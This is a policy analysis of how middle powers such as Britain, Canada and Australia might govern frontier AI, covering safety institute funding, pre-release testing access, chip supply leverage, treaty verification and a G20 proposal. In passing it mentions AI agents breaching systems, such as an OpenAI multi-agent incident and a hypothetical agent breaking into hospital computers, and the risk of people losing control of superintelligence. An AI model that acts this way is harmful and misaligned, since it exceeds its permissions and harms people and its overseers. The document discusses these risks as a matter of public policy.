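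Australian technology companies and AI experts told a parliamentary committee in October that the government should build domestic capability instead of relying solely on American companies training their models in Australia. According to *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026), they were willing to bypass free trade agreements so that the government could buy from Australian firms. The companies would profit from such a policy, and it might give the government more people who understand AI, but it would not make American models safer.

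Elsewhere, governments mostly compete to attract data centres. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer developers easier planning and quicker access to power, without requiring them to submit a model for testing. Alex Sobel's bill would at least make data centres record who uses their computing power, but ministers oppose it.

### Five institutes and one large budget

A safety institute needs an agreement with a developer to access a model before release, though it can do useful research without one. The five countries' institutes differ far more in funding and staff than in legal power.

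| Institute | Money | Staff | Access to frontier models | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A$120 million a year | More than 100 technical experts | More than 30 models tested by January 2026, by agreement | None |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | Small; also works through outside researchers | By agreement | None |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | Still recruiting in 2026 | By agreement; testing has begun | None; the government has promised compulsory testing |
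| South Korea | Paid for within a state research institute | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 | By agreement | None; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Japan | Paid for within a state IT agency | Roughly 30 before a planned doubling | By agreement, including one with Anthropic | None |

The budgets for the first three come from a Senate estimates hearing, where Australian senators question ministers about spending. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that Pocock asked why Australia's institute was getting so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. Only A$3.5 million of the Australian institute's funding was for the financial year then under way. Pocock said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. He also asked why it had not publicly announced the appointment of Kate Conroy, an air force AI specialist, to a senior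 post at the institute.

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was one part of a three-part national plan. He said the government had set it up inside a department, much like the British and Canadian institutes. This was true, but it described how the institute was organised, and the question had been about money.

Pocock's comparison with Britain was good, because Britain's institute has about 16 times as much to spend each year as Australia's. The comparison with Canada was weaker, because Australia's funding is slightly higher per person, averaging A$7.5 million a year to Canada's A$10 million. But a model costs the same to test however many people live in the country, so both budgets look small. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, pointed out that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion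 on research and development in 2025.

The Australian institute's budget matters more now than it did at the hearing. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 November the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the institute would independently test new models. The government had set aside A$29.9 million for an advisory body. Testing every frontier model sold in Australia is a much bigger job, and companies could fairly complain if an understaffed tester delayed their releases. The institute has made a sensible start. The Attorney-General's Department lists a finished project on risks from several AI agents acting together, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

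In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, independent MP Kate Chaney asked for up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute. She argued that Britain's institute got early access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, because of its funding, and that Australia had no such opportunity. Money helps, because a developer gains little from showing a model to people who lack the time or skill to test it. But Britain also started in 2023, before almost anyone else, and its large budget did not protect its access in September 2026.

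### When companies stop cooperating

Companies have their own reasons to let a government test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A developer would much rather have a friendly tester find these than an attacker. Government testers may also know secret details of weapons and cyberattacks that a company does not. And a company that volunteers for testing can argue that a law is unnecessary.

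These reasons were not enough to secure pre-release access in September. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI did not get to test before release. On 24 September, two days after Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Before that report, the decision had looked like Anthropic's own.

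The White House wanted the US to review American AI models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. An American official explained that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to secure American systems before any partner saw the models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

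AISI can examine a public model as any customer can, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. AISI regained access after 17 days, when the White House reversed its decision. Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, has said that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, a government that sees a powerful hacking model 17 days late has lost most of the benefit of seeing it early.

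A law giving AISI a right to test models would have helped in this case, because the White House had made a request, not issued an order, and the companies could have replied that they had a legal duty in Britain. Such a law would also work well against a company that was itself reluctant. It would protect Britain less well against a US government order, like the one given to Anthropic in June, because an American company caught between two legal commands would obey Washington. Britain could then ban the sale of the untested model, but Americans would go on using it.

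Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI reduce its dependence on early access by helping to build a British industry of private AI testers and doing more research on problems such as tracing what agents have done. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The proposals would give AISI something to offer during the next dispute, and they would also suit the smaller institutes, which can do good research without early access from Anthropic. They would be a poor substitute for early access, though, because a government needs to know what a model can do before criminals have it.

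The European Commission has strong legal powers but a small safety team. No government yet has both a strong legal right to test models and enough specialists to use it.

### Which powers are in force

The table covers frontier AI only. "Recommended" means a parliamentary committee has asked for the power, and "proposed" means it appears in a bill or a government plan. A dash means none of the governments or committees described so far has taken up the power. The powers in force are mostly untested.

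| Power | UK | Canada | Australia | South Korea | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for companies that sell frontier AI | Recommended | Recommended | Proposed by the government | In force, but may cover no model yet | In force | Refused in 2025 in favour of voluntary cooperation |
| Incident reporting | Recommended | Proposed in 2022; lapsed | Proposed by the government | Partly in force; deadlines in draft | In force | – |
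| Compulsory outside testing | Recommended | Recommended | Proposed by the government | – | In force; unused | – |
| Power to stop a product | Recommended | Proposed in 2022; lapsed | – | In force; unused | In force; unused | – |
| Safety conditions on data centres or training | Proposed in Sobel's bill; refused by ministers | – | Recommended | – | – | – |
| State testing body | Funded | Funded | Funded | Funded | Funded, within the AI Office | Funded |

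## Powers that need other states: chip supply, joint development and treaties

AI laboratories in California train their models on chips that depend on Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. Together, those three countries could make future chips much harder for the laboratories to buy. Middle powers could also pool their money to build their own frontier models, or agree to prohibit superintelligence. Under each plan, it makes sense for a government to accept the burdens only if other governments accept them too.

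### Who supplies the chips

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, according to MIRI, the American non-profit that Malo Bourgon runs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings, adds that Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply optics, wafers, materials and production equipment.

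| Step | Main suppliers | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US companies | Middle powers do not control this step |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Taiwan | Almost at once for new chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, Netherlands | Slowly, because installed machines keep working while spare parts last |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, US | Within months, once buyers had used up their stocks |
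| Materials and production equipment | Japan, with others in Europe and South Korea | Within months for chemicals that spoil; slowly for equipment |

An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. They cannot sell the chip without these stacks, so withholding Korean memory is one of the quickest ways a middle power could interrupt supply. Britain and Canada, whose legislators have talked most about superintelligence, control none of these steps in chip production.

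Even a complete cut-off of new chips would slow frontier training without ending it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also make each operation go three times as far every year, the effective total grows 15-fold a year. With no new chips, only the algorithms would improve, and developers would need about two and a half years to make the progress they now make in one. The delay could be shorter if companies moved chips from serving customers to training, or longer because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

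*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If so, the leverage from chip supply will eventually run out. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so countries cut off from new ones would gradually lose computing power. But MIRI has in mind a coalition that includes the United States and China, whereas middle powers acting alone would be trying to deplete the stocks of the countries with the most chips.

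### Why withholding them is so hard

The United States controls parts of the chip supply chain that other countries appear to own. ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how such rules drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into Washington's technology contest with Beijing. Chip controls can therefore work across borders, but so far Washington has directed them.

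Brookings expects Washington to react badly even to a friendly coalition that only wanted more independence. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts, threaten tariffs or use its security relationships. South Korea and Japan would find security pressure hard to ignore because they depend on American forces for their defence. Brookings opposes any use of chip supplies as leverage. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might try it if AI damaged their economies badly enough.

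An embargo on American companies alone would also help China, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and is trying to replace every step of the chip supply chain. An embargo on both countries would give both a reason to find other suppliers. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies kept their factories running and developed new sources. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Threatening an embargo probably gives a country more leverage than imposing one.

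None of the committee reports or bills described so far proposes withholding chip supplies for the sake of AI safety. David Krueger came closest when he told Canadian MPs that slowing AI might require eliminating advanced chips, but he was a witness, and Canada does not make such chips. Supplier states could instead require chipmakers to record where advanced chips go. The companies would keep their sales, and governments would have some of the information they would need to check compliance with a treaty.

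### Access that Washington can withdraw

When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings. American customers lost access too, which probably gave Washington a reason to end the dispute quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners and do much less harm to the United States.

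Oxford researchers raised this problem with MPs in early July. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports their estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers could become useless even though they are in Britain. The Commons science committee warned the next day that the UK might not be able to count "even on its allies" for technology.

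These figures also weaken the case for using data centres as leverage. A minister can refuse planning permission or cut off a building's electricity, but neither step lets the government run the computers inside.

Some countries might respond by aligning more closely with the United States. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper on how states might behave if they fail to cooperate, calls this a "Vassal's Wager", because the weaker state must hope its protector will keep respecting its sovereignty. The June order applied to allies as well as rivals, so a state pursuing this strategy would need a much firmer guarantee of access than friendly relations provide.

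G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI the same month, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme would help most if it stopped Washington from cutting partners off without warning. Australia and South Korea, which are not G7 members, would have to negotiate their own entry.

### A CERN or an Airbus for AI

The Oxford researchers want Britain to develop the next generation of AI with Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and other advanced middle powers, and cite CERN and Airbus as models. The idea of a "CERN for AI" predates their proposal. Elliot Jones examined it in an essay in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024).

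A consortium modelled on CERN would be quite different from one modelled on Airbus. European governments fund CERN together, and it publishes its physics for anyone to use. An AI laboratory that published everything could release dangerous capabilities that nobody could recall. Airbus grew out of a partnership between national aircraft makers and competes with Boeing to sell planes. A laboratory that had to win customers would face some of the same commercial pressure as OpenAI. A consortium meant to make AI safer would need rules that neither model provides, including one on who could order it to stop.

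Money is a further difficulty. If one training run cost $10 billion, the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues expect for the next generation, five equal partners would pay $2 billion each. They could afford that once, but frontier developers keep buying chips, hiring researchers and training new models. Brookings notes that five American companies are likely to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI because they would find it very hard to catch up.

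Brookings also wants middle powers to pool major training runs, but mainly to support AI in factories, hospitals and power grids. This is more realistic because Japan and South Korea already have strong industrial companies and useful data. However, they would still depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

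Washington might also object to a consortium. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. According to a Reuters report cited by Brookings, a draft State Department letter said that countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter. The draft seems aimed at a Chinese organisation, but its wording could also cover a British-led AI laboratory.

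Even if the partners solve these problems, another frontier project could add to the race that campaigners want to stop. Leicht reports that this worry has made safety groups reluctant to support frontier models in Europe, and he considers it a bad reason. He is probably right if the consortium stays well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, since they would have little reason to speed up in response. But if it caught up, every other developer would have one more rival to consider before slowing down, and the governments that owned it would have a reason to shield it from their own regulators.

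The consortium could still reduce risk by training experts and giving safety researchers a large model they could study without a company's permission. Its owners could also agree in advance to stop if defined danger signs appeared, and to let outsiders check. But Britain could get many of these benefits for far less money by sharing computing power for safety research, without trying to reach the frontier.

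### Promises that depend on other promises

Under a conditional commitment, a country agrees to prohibit an activity if specified other countries do the same. This addresses Lord Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium, because no country has to stop first. Alex Sobel's bill is unconditional, but Parliament could write a similar law that took effect only after named countries had passed their own.

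*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. As an invented example, suppose each of two rival states values winning the race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at −50 and a joint halt at 20, since both would keep the benefits of narrower AI. If anyone races, people lose control with probability *p*, which means a loss of 1,000 for each state.

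If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth:

25 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

A joint halt is better for both once *p* is above about 0.5%. But a state that races while the other halts is sure to win, unless people lose control. For that state, racing is worth:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

This is more than the 20 from a joint halt until *p* reaches about 7.3%.

| Risk that both states believe in | What each would do | What an agreement would need |
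|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Race | Something else of value to offer them |
| 0.5% to 7.3% | Prefer a joint halt, but cheat if the other halts | Verification and penalties |
| Above 7.3% | Halt if confident that the other will halt | Proof that the other has halted |

In the middle row, each state is tempted to continue while the other halts, because it would still benefit from the other's restraint. At a risk of 3%, cheating is worth 67, which is 47 more than halting. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a state that cheated, the penalty would have to exceed 94 to remove the temptation. In the last row, the states no longer want to cheat, but each will still race if it expects the other to, so a promise to halt if the other halts works best.

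The example omits much of real politics, but it suggests why the science matters so much to diplomacy. Governments that believed the higher estimates peers quoted in the House of Lords would need reassurance more than punishment. Opponents of a moratorium doubt that rivals would ever see it that way. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment a month before campaigners called for a prohibition in October 2025. His announcement shows what one company wanted while no agreement existed, but it doesn't show whether China's government would accept a joint halt.

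The condition for a treaty to take effect also matters, because it can give individual states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and 30 years later it has still not taken effect because some of them have refused. A ban on superintelligence that required ratification by the United States and China could give each the same veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by states that accounted for a set share of emissions. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after securing the EU's support for joining the World Trade Organization.

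### Checking whether anyone is cheating

MIRI has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Parties would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. They would move their AI chips into registered sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. The treaty would also require tracking of new chips, restrict some research and protect whistleblowers.

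MIRI's *Summary* sets the threshold for a registered site at the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Sixteen fit into two standard servers, so inspectors could not expect to find every hidden group. But at typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finishing in six months would take about 16,000 of them and more than 20 megawatts of electricity, which is much harder to hide. Better algorithms would shrink this margin every year, so the treaty would let its technical body update the thresholds.

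Verifying large training runs therefore looks feasible if states allow inspectors in. Research is harder to police because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a new idea will make AI training ten times cheaper. MIRI proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside selected organisations. Its proposal would also forbid citizens of member states from helping with banned research abroad, which many universities would resist.

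The draft also gives middle powers little say. Special inspections would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Middle powers would submit to inspection without a vote on the council. They would have more influence if they developed the verification tools themselves and offered neutral inspectors, since neither superpower is likely to trust the other's tools or inspectors.

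### A plan that does not wait for the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, the groups behind much of the testimony that Canadian MPs heard, have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start alone. They argue that once AI automates AI research, the leading country's advantage can only grow, until that country can dominate every other state. They also argue that if people lose control of the system, everyone may die. Middle powers would lose either way, so the groups conclude that most of them have an interest in stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

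Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research, with a penalty for each. Penalties would begin with tighter export controls and could rise to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see that it could weaken the other by joining, after which both would accept inspections.

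The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need roughly 900 million more people, so India or several other very large countries would have to join. India could then demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

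The assumption that a leader's advantage can only grow is plausible but unproven. Automated research might produce such an advantage, and AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. But Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are available very cheaply, so the leaders have not yet left everyone behind. If advantages remain temporary, middle powers have less reason to risk their economies.

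The plan also depends on members staying together under pressure. Leicht credits it with being honest about what an outside attempt to stop American development would require, but says it has no off-ramps and offers "great rewards for defection". Washington could promise one member cheap chips and threaten another with tariffs. The authors have accepted that their first version did not address this, and have suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. But a government that fears the penalties may never join. EU sanctions also need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so Washington might need to persuade only one to block them.

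The plan also has a timing problem. The authors expect economic pressure to work best early, before a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, but governments are least likely to accept an embargo before they have seen the danger. Later, a superpower might tolerate any economic loss for a chance of victory. The coalition would then be left with threats of sabotage or force against states with nuclear weapons, which could themselves lead to catastrophe.

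None of this rules out joint action by middle powers. Gabriel Alfour's proposal to regulate precursors jointly would share the costs without committing anyone to an embargo, and it is easier to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies a gap in research on the rules middle powers have adopted for general-purpose AI. A few years of joint incident reporting would show whether middle powers keep smaller promises before anyone relies on them for larger ones.

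### Preparing an agreement for later

Canadian government officials have heard the case for drafting a treaty before the superpowers want one. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) summarises a March 2025 workshop that the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, helped to host. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. The paper recommends preventing the development of superintelligence anywhere until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. It also recommends that, if leading AI powers will not cooperate, other governments lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. These recommendations do not represent government policy or every participant's view, but the workshop shows that officials had discussed the subject six months before the ethics committee began its study.

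Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. It recommends preparing links between experts, diplomatic back-channels like Cold War hotlines, and better ways for companies to share information with governments. These measures cost little and would help even if no treaty followed. OpenAI's message to an Australian public mailbox was a minor example of what happens without such measures.

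If governments wait for a crisis, they might draw the wrong lesson from it. After a serious cyberattack, for example, they might blame each other and speed up their military AI programmes. A draft agreement and people who already trust one another would make a better response more likely, but could not guarantee it.

One binding AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. Britain, the EU and the United States signed immediately, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. States that ratify the convention must manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

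The convention was not written with superintelligence in mind. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt work that protects national security. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent might break into private medical records could arguably bring such research under the convention. However, the convention provides no international inspectors or fines, so its effect on frontier developers depends on national laws.

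### The chances of a G20 agreement

Andy Burnham is proposing something more modest than a ban. He wants the G20 to adopt four principles as a Manchester Compact in November 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that this is a proposal, not an agreed pact. The G20's members include the EU, the United States, China and every other country whose parliament is discussed here. Its declarations are not legally binding, and it does not include Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced chips.

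*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. He planned to assure Donald Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. Trump has acknowledged some dangers from AI but called warnings about an existential threat a "HOAX". *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham was also building an AI defence partnership with Washington. The partnership may make Trump more willing to listen to him, but Trump could also withhold it if Britain pushes too hard.

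The American government has campaigned against the kind of institutions that would give the principles force. At a G20 technology meeting in September, it urged members not to set up new bodies to regulate AI. The News International's *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) quotes Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at an American think tank, as seeing growing urgency in Washington to keep other countries using American technology. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) reports that sources told reporters in July that the United States was hollowing out the G20's agenda and treating its December summit in Miami as a "backdrop" for Trump to meet Xi Jinping.

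China's public position is closer to Burnham's. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 founding members, and may prefer to set rules there. Xi's support for human control does not mean China would accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Mathis (2026) found observers sceptical that either government had the will to restrain the technology.

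Other G20 members could easily accept some of the principles. The EU and South Korea already have incident-reporting rules, and Australia has promised them. Japan might agree if the compact stayed voluntary. Independent checks would be the hardest principle to agree on, especially if they meant placing experts inside companies, because the United States and China would both worry about spies.

Britain also has little time and its government is divided, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site ENIKOS summarised on 4 December. The analysis compared Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown had the advantage of acting after banks had failed, when every large economy was suffering. OpenAI's agents have embarrassed several governments, but some governments are not yet frightened.

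A declaration in 2027 that people should keep control of AI seems achievable, particularly if it lets each country decide how. The US government already expects developers to report security incidents, so countries could also agree on a common reporting format. A binding limit on training or a ban on superintelligence is very unlikely that soon unless something changes Trump's mind.

In the Chatham House paper *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort to prevent loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. Another Chatham House paper, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), says that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. Burnham could seek agreement with the superpowers and work with middle powers at the same time, provided he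 does not make the second depend on the first. Limits on frontier development need the superpowers, but a shared incident register, joint testing and a common list of questions for companies do not.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that previous crises show middle powers are stronger together. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Canadian hospital's computer systems, British and Australian officials could search their own systems for the same traces within hours. They would need to agree beforehand on whom to call and which company secrets they could share. Their parliaments could ask ministers to negotiate that agreement without waiting for the meetings in Miami or Manchester.
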